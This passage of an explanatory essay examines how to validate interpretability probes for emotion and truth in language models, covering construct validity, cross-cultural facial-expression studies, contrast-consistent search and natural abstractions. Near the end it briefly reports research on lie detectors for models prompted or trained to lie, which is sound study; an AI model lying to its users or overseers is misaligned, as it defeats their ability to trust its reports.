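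The anger probe correlates reasonably well with reported anger (0.45), but almost equally well with reported fear (0.43), and sampling error could easily produce that difference. It also correlates 0.70 with the fear probe. It may be measuring general distress, which rises with both emotions.

The 0.70 isn't enough to establish this, because both probes might be responding to something about the transcripts, such as how dramatically people talk. But in that case, the correlation between reported anger and the fear probe should be closer to 0.15 than to the observed 0.43. With all the scores on the same scale, subtracting each person's fear from their anger shows which emotion is stronger. Self-reports and observers' ratings still correlate at 0.49 on this difference, but self-reports and probes correlate at only 0.04. The probes can detect that someone had a bad day, but they give almost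 no information about whether the person was more angry than afraid.

Real tests have failed in the same way. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a social intelligence test from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with matching parts of a test of general mental alertness at 0.31 to 0.48, so the results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability. Strong method effects were also common. In a study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske thought that most tests probably failed the third requirement.

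Passing shows only that a probe distinguishes its trait from the others in the table. An anger probe that separates anger from fear might still fail to separate it from disgust or contempt, and an evaluator has to add those traits to the table to find out.

### How independent the methods are

Agreement between methods is informative only if the methods don't share errors. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* (2026) used three language models as its methods and had them rate 1,626 occupations on six kinds of vocational interest. Ratings of the same interest by different models correlated at 0.949 on average, and ratings of different interests at about zero. These correlations easily meet Campbell and Fiske's first two requirements. But the models had the same prompt and overlapping training data, so the researchers describe the result as agreement among models, not accuracy.

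The same problem arises when an evaluator fits a probe to observers' ratings and then counts the probe's agreement with observers as new evidence. Thompson describes a useful precaution from the study of past climates, where researchers tend not to calibrate their indirect measures against one another, so that an unnoticed error in one doesn't spread to the rest.

Independent methods will sometimes disagree. Campbell and Fiske list three explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the trait isn't a single thing. Constructionists would often expect the third for anger. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga objects that researchers have no agreed rule for combining conflicting results, so extra methods can create the problem they are supposed to solve. Thompson replies that disagreement can be productive, and cites geodesists who had two conflicting measures of how flattened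 the Earth is at the poles and learned more by investigating the conflict than they would have by forcing the values to agree. Such investigations can take decades, however, so Thompson's reply is less helpful to somebody who has to decide next week whether to rely on a probe. That person should probably treat an unexplained conflict as a failed test.

### General factors in tests of language models

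People who evaluate language models rarely run checks of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks for similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the overall pattern is clear enough.

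Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the intended ability and nothing else. For example, a model can fail a reasoning test because it didn't produce the required output format, so they suggest testing formatting separately. Formatting skill causes the same problem here that distress caused for the distress probe.

For benchmarks, the most common stand-in of this kind may be model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, examined the use of factor analysis to extract a few underlying abilities from many benchmark scores. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so the main "ability" extracted is often little more than the number of parameters. In Kearns's alternative, size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with an allowance for measurement error. It removed the dominant factor and predicted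 results on new benchmarks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws.

A factor that tracks model size may be real rather than an artefact. Larger models may be better in general, just as people who score high on distress may really be distressed. But it would be a mistake to name the factor "mathematical reasoning" just because mathematics tests contributed to it.

### When the same score means different things

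So far the example has assumed that a score means the same thing for everybody. Psychologists call this assumption measurement invariance, and they usually write it with a simple equation:

*x* = *t* + *l* × *c* + *e*

Here *x* is the score and *c* is the construct, such as how angry someone is. The intercept *t* is the average score of people with *c* = 0, the loading *l* is how much the score rises when *c* rises by one unit, and *e* is random error. A measure is invariant if *t* and *l* are the same in every group.

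Suppose a probe scores texts by two groups of writers, with *l* = 1 for both but *t* = 1 for the first group and *t* = 3 for the second, who write more bluntly. Writers whose anger is 4 score 5 on average in the first group and 7 in the second. Comparing the group averages would make the blunt writers look angrier. Changes in score are still comparable, because a rise of 2 in anger adds 2 to the score in either group.

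Unequal loadings distort that comparison too. Let *t* = 1 for both groups, with *l* = 1 for the first and *l* = 0.5 for the second. If everyone's anger rises from 4 to 8, the first group's average score rises from 5 to 9 and the second's from 3 to 5, so the second group seems to have reacted half as much. A cut-off score of 6 would flag people in the first group once their anger passed 5, but people in the second only once it passed 10.

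Researchers can detect some of this by using several items, such as different questions about anger, and fitting the equation to each item in each group. A question that one group understands differently will then stand out from the others. But suppose that all the items are biased in the same direction, with each intercept higher by *l* × *k*. The equation for every item becomes

*x* = (*t* + *l* × *k*) + *l* × *c* + *e* = *t* + *l* × (*c* + *k*) + *e*

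The researcher would see exactly the same scores if the items were fair and the second group were angrier by *k*. The evaluator cannot distinguish these two cases by any analysis of the scores, and so needs other evidence, such as how people in the two groups later behave.

Such differences can have a large effect. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, participants in several countries recorded their faces while watching short clips and reported what they felt. The researchers described each recording with 102 measurements of expression. They then trained a model on the American responses to predict the average feelings a clip evoked, using viewers' average expression. Its predictions correlated with the reported feelings at 0.70 in the United States but at 0.01 in Japan. A model trained on Japanese responses reached 0.80, so Japanese expressions did contain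 information about what people felt.

The researchers next normalised each measurement within each country, by subtracting the country's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The American model's correlation in Japan rose from 0.01 to 0.67. In terms of the equation, and leaving out random error,

(*x* − average of *x*) / SD of *x* = (*c* − average of *c*) / SD of *c*

so *t* and *l* both disappear. (Rescaling a single measurement wouldn't affect a correlation. It matters here because the model adds up many measurements, and these differ between the countries by different amounts.) Most of the apparent difference in what expressions meant was therefore a difference in how strongly people made them. Amusement, disgust, joy and romance showed over 60% more strongly on faces in North America and Europe than in Japan.

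However, normalising also removes any real difference between the countries' averages. Afterwards, a researcher can say that Japanese and American viewers made similar faces at the same clips, but not which group found the clips funnier. The researchers attribute the weaker Japanese expressions to display tendencies, but weaker feelings would have much the same effect on a face. Comparing the two countries' self-reports to find out which explanation is right would raise the question of invariance again.

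The study also had only 61 participants in Japan, and its instructions told everyone to use their face expressively. The high correlations are for averages over many viewers. From a single recording, the model's predictions correlated with the average feeling at only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan, and a single recording is closer to what a system has when it watches one person through a camera.

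Agreement between English and Japanese self-reports depended on what people were rating. After correction for noise, ratings of fear, sadness and amusement correlated at over 0.9 between the two languages across the clips. Ratings of valence correlated at 0.74 and those of arousal at about zero (−0.065). Far fewer people rated valence and arousal than the specific emotions, but the result is still a reason to doubt that arousal is a neutral scale for comparing cultures.

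### Six million videos and 423,193 imitations

The largest study of expressions in everyday life is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, which Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues at Google published in *Nature* in December 2020. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* explains the procedure. English-speaking raters in India labelled the expressions in 186,744 short YouTube clips, and the researchers used these labels to train a neural network to recognise 16 expressions, including triumph, pain and doubt. They applied it to six million videos from 144 countries. For half of the videos, a second network identified the social context, such as a wedding or weightlifting, from what the video showed. For the other half, a third network used only the accompanying words, in case people's faces had influenced the second network.

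The same expressions were associated with similar contexts in all 12 regions of the world, such as "triumph" with sporting events and "amusement" with practical jokes. The association was slightly weaker when the contexts came from words. According to UC Berkeley's announcement, by Yasmin Anwar, cultures share about 70% of the expressions.

In a *Nature* commentary on the study, Barrett pointed out that all the raters came from one culture and had to choose from a list of emotion words. They could label a face "anger" but not "scowl", so the network learned both what faces look like and what the raters believed they mean. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the researchers measured every region with the same method.

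This objection is strong against the names of the expressions but weaker against the pattern. The raters in India had no influence on how sports fans in Brazil and Kenya moved their faces, so if the network finds the same configuration at matches in both countries, the faces are probably similar in some way, whatever the expression is called. But the study can't show that Kenyans would call the expression triumph, or that the people in the videos felt triumphant. Cowen agrees about the second point and says the same expression at sporting events might go with more positive feelings in one culture than in another. People also choose what to film and upload, and they may choose similar moments everywhere.

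In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) dealt with part of Barrett's objection by using raters from every country they studied. They recruited 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Each person looked at some of 4,659 photographs of faces, imitated the expressions in front of a webcam and rated each one on 48 emotions and mental states. This produced 423,193 imitations, which other people in the same countries then rated.

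The imitations separate the expression from the person making it. A rater might see more anger in a photograph of a man than in one of a woman with the same expression. The researchers assigned photographs to participants at random, so men and women of different ages imitated the same angry face in different rooms. They trained a network to predict the ratings from these imitations, so it couldn't succeed by learning who was in the original picture.

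They also avoided giving the network translations of the emotion words. It had 288 separate outputs, one for each of the 48 concepts in each of the six countries, and nothing linked "anger" in the United States with the corresponding word in Venezuela, or even with "anger" in South Africa. Any similarity between countries in the facial movements that went with these words was therefore an empirical finding.

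Brooks and colleagues found 28 dimensions of expression that had a reliable meaning in at least one country, and count 21 of them as highly universal. For 12 of the 21, including anger, fear and disgust, the expression went with direct translations of the same word in all six countries. Four more went with closely related words, such as "contemplation" in some countries and "doubt" in others. The remaining five showed a consistent pattern but weren't statistically significant in Ethiopia, which had by far the fewest participants, so 16 is a safer count than 21. Other expressions differed more between countries. For example, one that meant awkwardness in three countries went with determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela. The six countries had 63% of the variation in meaning in common, and the rest combines cultural differences, imperfect translations and sampling error in unknown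 proportions.

The researchers still chose the 48 concepts, so Barrett's complaint about fixed lists of emotion words applies here too. All the participants had a webcam and an internet connection, unlike the Fore and most of the Himba. The study also measures agreement about what a face conveys to others, not accuracy about what the person feels.

Several of the researchers, including Brooks and Cowen, work for Hume AI, a company that develops emotion AI and so has an interest in faces being informative. It also employs some of the team behind the study of Japanese and American viewers. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the summary data and code are public. But the largest studies come from overlapping teams using similar methods, so a replication by researchers who expect a different answer would be more useful than another million videos.

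### Emotion words in different languages

In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues studied vocabulary instead of faces. They searched nearly 2,500 languages for words that cover two emotion concepts. Persian, for example, has a word that can mean both grief and regret. If many languages in a family use one word for two emotions, their speakers probably regard the two as similar. The networks of emotions built from these shared words differed considerably between language families, and families that were geographically closer had more similar networks. But the networks tended to separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions in every family, and activation also helped to organise them.

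This evidence has different weaknesses from the studies of faces, so it is a useful addition. Dictionaries depend on translation, and a shared word doesn't prove that speakers fail to notice a difference between its meanings (English speakers use "hot" for both chillies and ovens). The dictionary evidence implies that, in a model trained on several languages, an "anger" probe built from English words may have neighbours in another language that an English speaker wouldn't expect. An evaluator should check how speakers of that language use the words before calling the difference an error.

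### Cases where rival concepts disagree

More methods and more cultures won't help if anger, distress and hostile language always occur together in the material. The evaluator has to find or write cases in which one occurs without the others. Campbell and Fiske mention an old version of this idea from research on animal learning. If a hen has learned to peck at a 6 cm card and not at a 4 cm one, it may have learned "6 cm" or "the larger one". Offering it a choice between 6 cm and 9 cm cards helps show which, because a hen that learned "the larger one" should peck at the 9 cm card.

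For the anger probe, four kinds of text would separate three rivals:

| Text | Anger | General distress | Hostile words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman writes a courteous complaint, close to tears, after an airline loses her luggage for the third time | Yes | Yes | No |
| A man waits for the result of a biopsy | No | Yes | No |
| Two friends happily insult each other over a card game | No | No | Yes |
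| A tenant relishes denouncing a crooked landlord to a cheering crowd | Yes | No | Yes |

Each rival predicts a different column. An ordinary test set would hardly distinguish them, because most angry texts also express distress and hostility. If the correct labels for anger and distress differ on only 3 texts in 100, a perfect distress detector scores 97% at detecting anger, but it scores zero on a test containing only texts where the labels differ.

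Unusual texts can also cause a model to fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. The evaluator should therefore include equally odd texts on which the rival concepts give the same answer. If the probe gets those wrong too, its errors come from the oddness of the texts rather than from confusing anger with distress. Kearns notes that paraphrasing a question or changing the names in it can shift a language model's score considerably, so the evaluator should also test several versions of each text to see whether the verdict changes.

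The evaluator gets the correct answers from the target chosen at the start, for example by asking members of the chosen community. Sometimes the members will disagree, and about half may say that the tenant is enjoying himself too much to be angry. No verdict from the model could then count as correct, although a graded probe might reasonably give an intermediate score.

To test whether a person understands a concept that a model uses, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking them to predict the model's verdicts on new examples and counting how often they are right. In one of the paper's examples, a person learns from talking to a model that its concept of a good response favours flowery language, then predicts which new responses it would rate highly.

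An evaluator could adapt this to check a feature's name. One group of people learns only that the feature is called "anger" and predicts how it classifies the difficult texts. A second group makes the same predictions after seeing twenty of the feature's past classifications but not its name. If the feature is the ordinary concept, the first group should do about as well as people do when they predict one another's answers, and the second should do little better. But if the first group gets 60% right and the second 85%, the second group has learned something about the feature that the word "anger" doesn't convey. Asking them what rule they used may reveal what it is.

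The test needs difficult texts because both groups would do well on easy ones whatever the feature was. It is also expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest replacing some of the human participants with language models during development. This is reasonable for trying out a procedure, but it gives much weaker evidence that a feature matches the human concept. A language model may predict another model's judgments well because both learned the same mistaken idea of anger from the same text.

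## Finding truth inside a model without labels

The tests described so far all need people who can say which cases count as anger. Truth is harder to test this way because people can label easy statements such as "cats are mammals" but often can't label the ones where a model's knowledge would be most useful. For example, if a model could detect malicious code in a long program and no reviewer could, nobody could label such programs to train a probe. A probe trained on labels that repeat common mistakes would also learn what people believe instead of what is true.

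### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used logic in place of labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts by writing out both answers to each question, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*<sup>+</sup>) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*<sup>−</sup>). Exactly one of the two texts is true. The researchers record the model's activity on each text and subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that the final word no longer distinguishes them. They then adjust a linear probe *p*, which gives every text a score between 0 and 1, to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

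[*p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) − (1 − *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>))]<sup>2</sup> + min(*p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>), *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>))<sup>2</sup>

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by scoring every statement 0.5, so the second term penalises any pair in which neither score is close to 0.

| *p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) | *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>) | First term | Second term | Total |
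|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect truth detector has a total loss of 0, but so does a detector that gets every answer wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore measured each probe's accuracy with its answers as given and with them reversed, and kept the higher figure. Choosing between the two gave the correct answers a small role in the evaluation, and it meant that no probe could score below 50%.

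"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested a probe trained without labels on six models and ten datasets. The probe's accuracy averaged 71.2%, excluding one model that had trained on most of the same data. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. Many of the questions were about the tone of a review or the topic of an article, so "truth" here meant the correct answer to a task as well as a fact about the world. But when the label-free probe was trained only on Amazon reviews, it averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, which suggests it had found something more general than sentiment.

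The method also seemed to find knowledge that a model's answers didn't show. When a prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. (Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on the models, so the drop may have come from the unusual format and not from imitation of the errors.)

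### Other features that satisfy the same condition

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can have this logical structure, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to have it. For any such property, let *h* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set *p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) = *h* and *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>) = 1 − *h*. The first term is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]<sup>2</sup> = 0. The second is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to the disentanglement theorem, and in both cases more data wouldn't help.

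The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, so the probe has to combine the property with the answer, scoring "Yes" high after one kind of question and "No" high after the other.

Experiments have produced such probes. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each film-review prompt. Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. Principal component analysis and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Many of the 50 runs of contrast-consistent search, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, did the same, some of them perfectly.

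Few real datasets contain anything like this, so the researchers next inserted the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert. The methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe might only have detected whether the proposed answer repeated the word attributed to Alice.

Another version removed that cue. Alice answered sample questions about the topics of texts. Because she disliked capitalism, she always answered wrongly when the topic was a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent search runs gave the wrong answer she would have given. The other unsupervised methods were mostly correct. Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the models still represented the right answers.

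Negation caused problems even without a planted distraction. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) paired plain sentences with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Contrast-consistent search reached only 50% to 57% accuracy. At one layer, the probe's average score was 0.990 for plain sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, so it had satisfied the logical condition almost perfectly by learning to detect negation. Averaged word embeddings, Barenholtz's baseline for emotion, could presumably detect negation too. The probe had a small hidden layer, which gave it more freedom to find such solutions than a linear probe has, but the other settings tested gave similar results.

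Labels didn't prevent the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on labelled, non-negated statements about other subjects. At the same layer, the probe classified 82.1% of non-negated scientific statements correctly but only 37.3% of negated ones, where guessing would give about 50%. It may have been responding to whether words like "earth", "orbits" and "sun" belong together, regardless of negation.

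### How the method's defenders can reply

Negation now looks like a solvable problem. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves expected that a better way of removing the grammatical difference would help. *Truth is Universal*, which responds to their result, presents a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

The objection about other people's beliefs is harder to answer. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that logic can't separate truth from properties such as "true and commonly believed" or "believed by most people". A probe's values for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but a probe for "true and commonly believed" should give 0 to both a little-known truth and its negation. "Believed by most people" is harder to rule out, since on familiar questions most people accept either the statement or its negation.

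Collin Burns has argued that a model will represent only a few features of this kind, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own view by testing each feature on questions that nobody can answer yet. A feature for what people would say should give no clear answer to these questions, while the feature for the model's own view might give one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that there are probably many such features, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

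The number of candidates may matter less than either side suggests. Ten questions could reduce a thousand candidates to one if each ruled out half of those remaining. But somebody would have to find questions on which the candidates disagree and know which answers match the model's own view. The candidates would also have to include that view, and nobody has shown that this kind of search would find it.

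### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for truth in a model's predictions instead of its internal activity. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. For labels *y<sub>i</sub>* on examples *x<sub>i</sub>*, it tries to maximise

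*U* = α × Σ log *P*(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

Here α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. Suppose there are three proposed solutions to arithmetic problems. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other two, the logarithms add up to −0.32. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, they add up to −2.08. The method therefore gives a higher score to labels that seem to follow a single rule. Labelling every solution correct would also be very predictable, so the method also counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both labelled correct.

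There are far too many possible labellings to try them all. The search starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, chooses its most predictable label and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise *U* and occasionally accepts one that lowers *U* to avoid getting stuck.

Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at judging arithmetic solutions and answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels at judging which reply was more helpful and harmless. When guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, the method was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with human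 labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

Later tests weaken these results as evidence for this method. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues came close to the same accuracy on the arithmetic and helpfulness data with much simpler procedures, such as feeding a model's own answers back to it as examples. On the helpfulness data, one example with a random label worked almost as well as several correctly labeled ones. In such cases the model probably needed only to see the format of the task.

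Shrivastava and colleagues also found that information about the correct answers had leaked into the TruthfulQA test, because the rule against contradictions specified which responses to a question shared a correct label. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that isn't a seat of national government, and the rule groups several wrong answers together. If the model recognises one of them as wrong, it labels the others as wrong too, without knowing anything about them.

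They also had trouble reproducing the original method. On the helpfulness data, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. A researcher would need the correct answers to know when to stop at the peak, and the method is meant for people who don't have them.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods work. A set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns high joint probability also has a short description, given what the model has learned, and preferring short descriptions guards against overfitting. But a widespread misconception may also have a short description.

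### The wanted concept has to be prominent

These successes and failures seem to depend on whether the wanted concept is already prominent in the model for the examples used. Burns and colleagues found that principal component analysis, which ignores the logical condition, averaged 70.1% on their datasets, only 1.1 points below contrast-consistent search, which suggests that the condition contributed little. The pairs had been arranged so that truth was the main remaining difference, and almost any method could find it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which attempts to repair contrast-consistent search, points out that the method implicitly assumes truth is the most prominent feature after the wording of the answer.

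Principal component analysis can find Alice's opinion instead of truth if her opinion has a larger effect on the model's activity. Suppose that truth adds 1 to the difference in activity between the two texts of a pair, along one direction, when "Yes" is correct and subtracts 1 when it isn't, and that Alice's opinion adds or subtracts 2 along another direction. If half of the cases go each way, truth has a variance of 1 and Alice's opinion has a variance of 4, so the direction of her opinion is the first principal component. The variance due to truth also depends on the share *q* of questions for which "Yes" is correct. It equals 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 1 for a balanced set but only about 0.04 when *q* is 99%.

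Wen and colleagues showed the limit of their method with a deliberately arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. When the prompt asked only for the better poem, the model did no better than chance. The model surely represents whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing linked that to quality.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested prominence more systematically in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* by adding irrelevant features to arithmetic solutions and measuring the loss of accuracy. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. In another test, the question in the prompt was whether politicians' statements were factually correct,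 but nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues explain these results by how prominent each feature is in the model. The explanation is plausible but partly circular, because they judged prominence mainly by which features the methods found. A stronger test would be to first measure each feature's share of the variation in the model's activity, then use those measurements to predict which feature the methods will find.

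Unbalanced data also caused failures. The researchers trained probes on computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, as might happen when someone is looking for rare attacks. None of the methods trained on this data reached an AUC above 0.75 at separating safe from malicious commands. A probe trained on labeled examples of simple size comparisons reached 0.87 in a large model but only 0.67 in a smaller one. But imbalance isn't always harmful. Contrast-consistent search worked at least as well on arithmetic when every solution in the training set was wrong, which surprised the researchers and doesn't fit the simple calculation above.

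The methods also failed to show when a question had no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic with political opinions, hoping to see extreme scores for the arithmetic and middling ones for the opinions. For every method, the arithmetic accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, where 50% would mean equal confidence in both. Contrast-consistent search tends to produce extreme scores for both because they lower its training loss. If a model assigns a claim a 60% probability, scores of 0.6 for the claim and 0.4 for its negation give a loss of 0.16, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of almost zero.

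Combining several probes, or adding labels from easier tasks, sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues tested only a substitute for internal coherence maximization that takes less compute and had given similar accuracy. The original method probably has the same problem, since agreement with a character and political leaning are the kind of coherent rules it looks for.

### Logic and later answers

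Truth offers checks that emotion lacks, because logic connects statements in ways that don't depend on anybody's usage. If a probe accepts "the bridge is closed" and "the ferry is running", it should also accept the two joined by "and". No comparable rule determines how angry someone must be if they are also afraid. Burns and colleagues suggest using "and" to find out which of a probe's two groups contains the true statements. If we join a statement from one group to a statement from the other, one is true and the other false, so the combined statement is false. The group the probe puts it in should be the false one.

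More rules of this kind would probably eliminate probes for random words, but they wouldn't eliminate one for the beliefs of a consistent person who is wrong about the world. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent many such people.

To rule those out, an evaluator needs to check the probe against facts. Some questions are hard now but will have clear answers later, such as whether a drug trial will succeed. The evaluator can record the probe's answers now and score them when the results arrive, but should decide in advance which direction counts as "true". Suppose most people turn out to be right on 140 of 200 such yes-or-no questions and wrong on 60. A probe for popular belief would score 70% overall but get none of the 60 right. A probe that got 45 of the 60 right would be tracking something other than popular belief, and luck would be a poor explanation, since guessing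 would get about 30. The evaluator should also check the other 140, because a probe that reversed popular opinion would get all 60 right. This test can't be used for a question like whether a man was angry in March, because no later event will settle it. Even if he resigns or apologises, people can still disagree about what he felt.

Passing such a test supports relying on the probe only for similar questions under similar conditions. *Did You Lie?* compares lie detectors on models prompted to lie and models trained to lie. The detectors worked better on more capable models when the lying was prompted, but every detector that relied on the model's internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie.

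## Applying the checks to human values

No later event will show whether a division of money was fair, so an evaluator can't score a fairness probe the way they would score a forecast. Some researchers still expect ordinary training to give models a usable concept of human values. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) sets out this hope, starting with the example of trees.

A program that simulated every molecule in a forest would predict whatever the trees do, but it would have no simple quantity for "tree". Neural networks that learn to predict their data often do, and researchers find single neurons or directions in them that respond to trees. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of one part of the world that keeps the information relevant to distant parts. The shape of one oak's leaves helps predict the next oak, but the position of one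 of its molecules doesn't. A network with limited capacity will therefore keep the summary and discard the molecular detail. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are natural abstractions, and that many kinds of mind converge on approximately the same ones.

Wentworth put the chance that predictive training produces a simple representation of human values at about 70%. Developers would then train the system on data about what people want. Such data are only a stand-in for values, but a system that already represents values could score well by using that representation. For this to work, the data must be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn exactly how people produced them. He allowed that no data may meet both conditions. He gave this second training step a 10% to 20% chance of working and the whole path about 10%. The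 main failure he expected was that developers, by trial and error, would end up with systems that only look right. If the path worked, the system would pursue the values themselves instead of an approximation.

A commenter on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) objected that languages, cultures and even academic fields form different abstractions, although human brains are nearly identical. The face-sorting study fits both the hypothesis and the objection, since Himba and American participants both put smiling faces together but grouped scowls and pouts differently. The hypothesis may hold for some concepts and fail for others, and fairness could be in either group. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that work on natural abstractions still has too few concrete examples with the mathematics worked out. Wentworth has since clarified that he expects the things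 people care about, such as other people, to be natural abstractions, and that he is agnostic about whether values themselves are. This position is easier to believe but offers less assurance about values, because a model with an excellent concept of a person could still have a poor concept of what is fair to one.

### Valuing things nobody observes

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) also describes what Wentworth considers the main conceptual obstacle. In its example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A genocide is taking place in one world, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. The person ranks other worlds low because their pictures include news photographs of mass graves, and the AI may conclude that people object to the news coverage rather than to the genocide.

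The person cares about the killing, which is a hidden variable in their model of the world. Wentworth imagines someone who chooses actions to maximise the expected value of *u*(*X*), where *X* includes everything in that person's model, most of it unobserved. The AI should raise *u*(*X*) itself, but the rankings show only the person's estimate of it.

Another difficulty is that *X* belongs to the person's model, which may be wrong. Someone may, for example, value the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model will predict the world badly, and an AI with a better model may contain nothing that matches "ghost". Fairness could have a milder form of this problem. If someone thinks a fair society gives people what they deserve, their idea of deserving may assume a kind of free will that doesn't exist.

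The natural abstraction hypothesis partly answers this. If a concept is a natural abstraction, the person's model and the AI's model both contain it, and in both it tracks the same pattern in the world. The AI then has something real to aim at, which it wouldn't have if the concept were ghosts.

Watching what people do is not enough to find their values either. Most people want strangers on other continents to be happy, but their choices may never affect those strangers, so we can't tell from those choices how much they care. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem, because an AI has to predict the rest of a person's values from the few that their actions reveal.

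### Mistaking ignorance for a preference

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case in which a learner misjudges someone's values because it is wrong about their beliefs about the world. Alice wants coffee and prefers the bakery, but the only way there is through a building she wrongly believes is locked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

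The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what a person wants, *R*, from the path they take, ζ:

*P*(*R* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*) *P*(*R*)

Rane and colleagues infer *R* together with *T̃*, the person's simplified picture of how the world works:

*P*(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) *P*(*R*, *T̃*)

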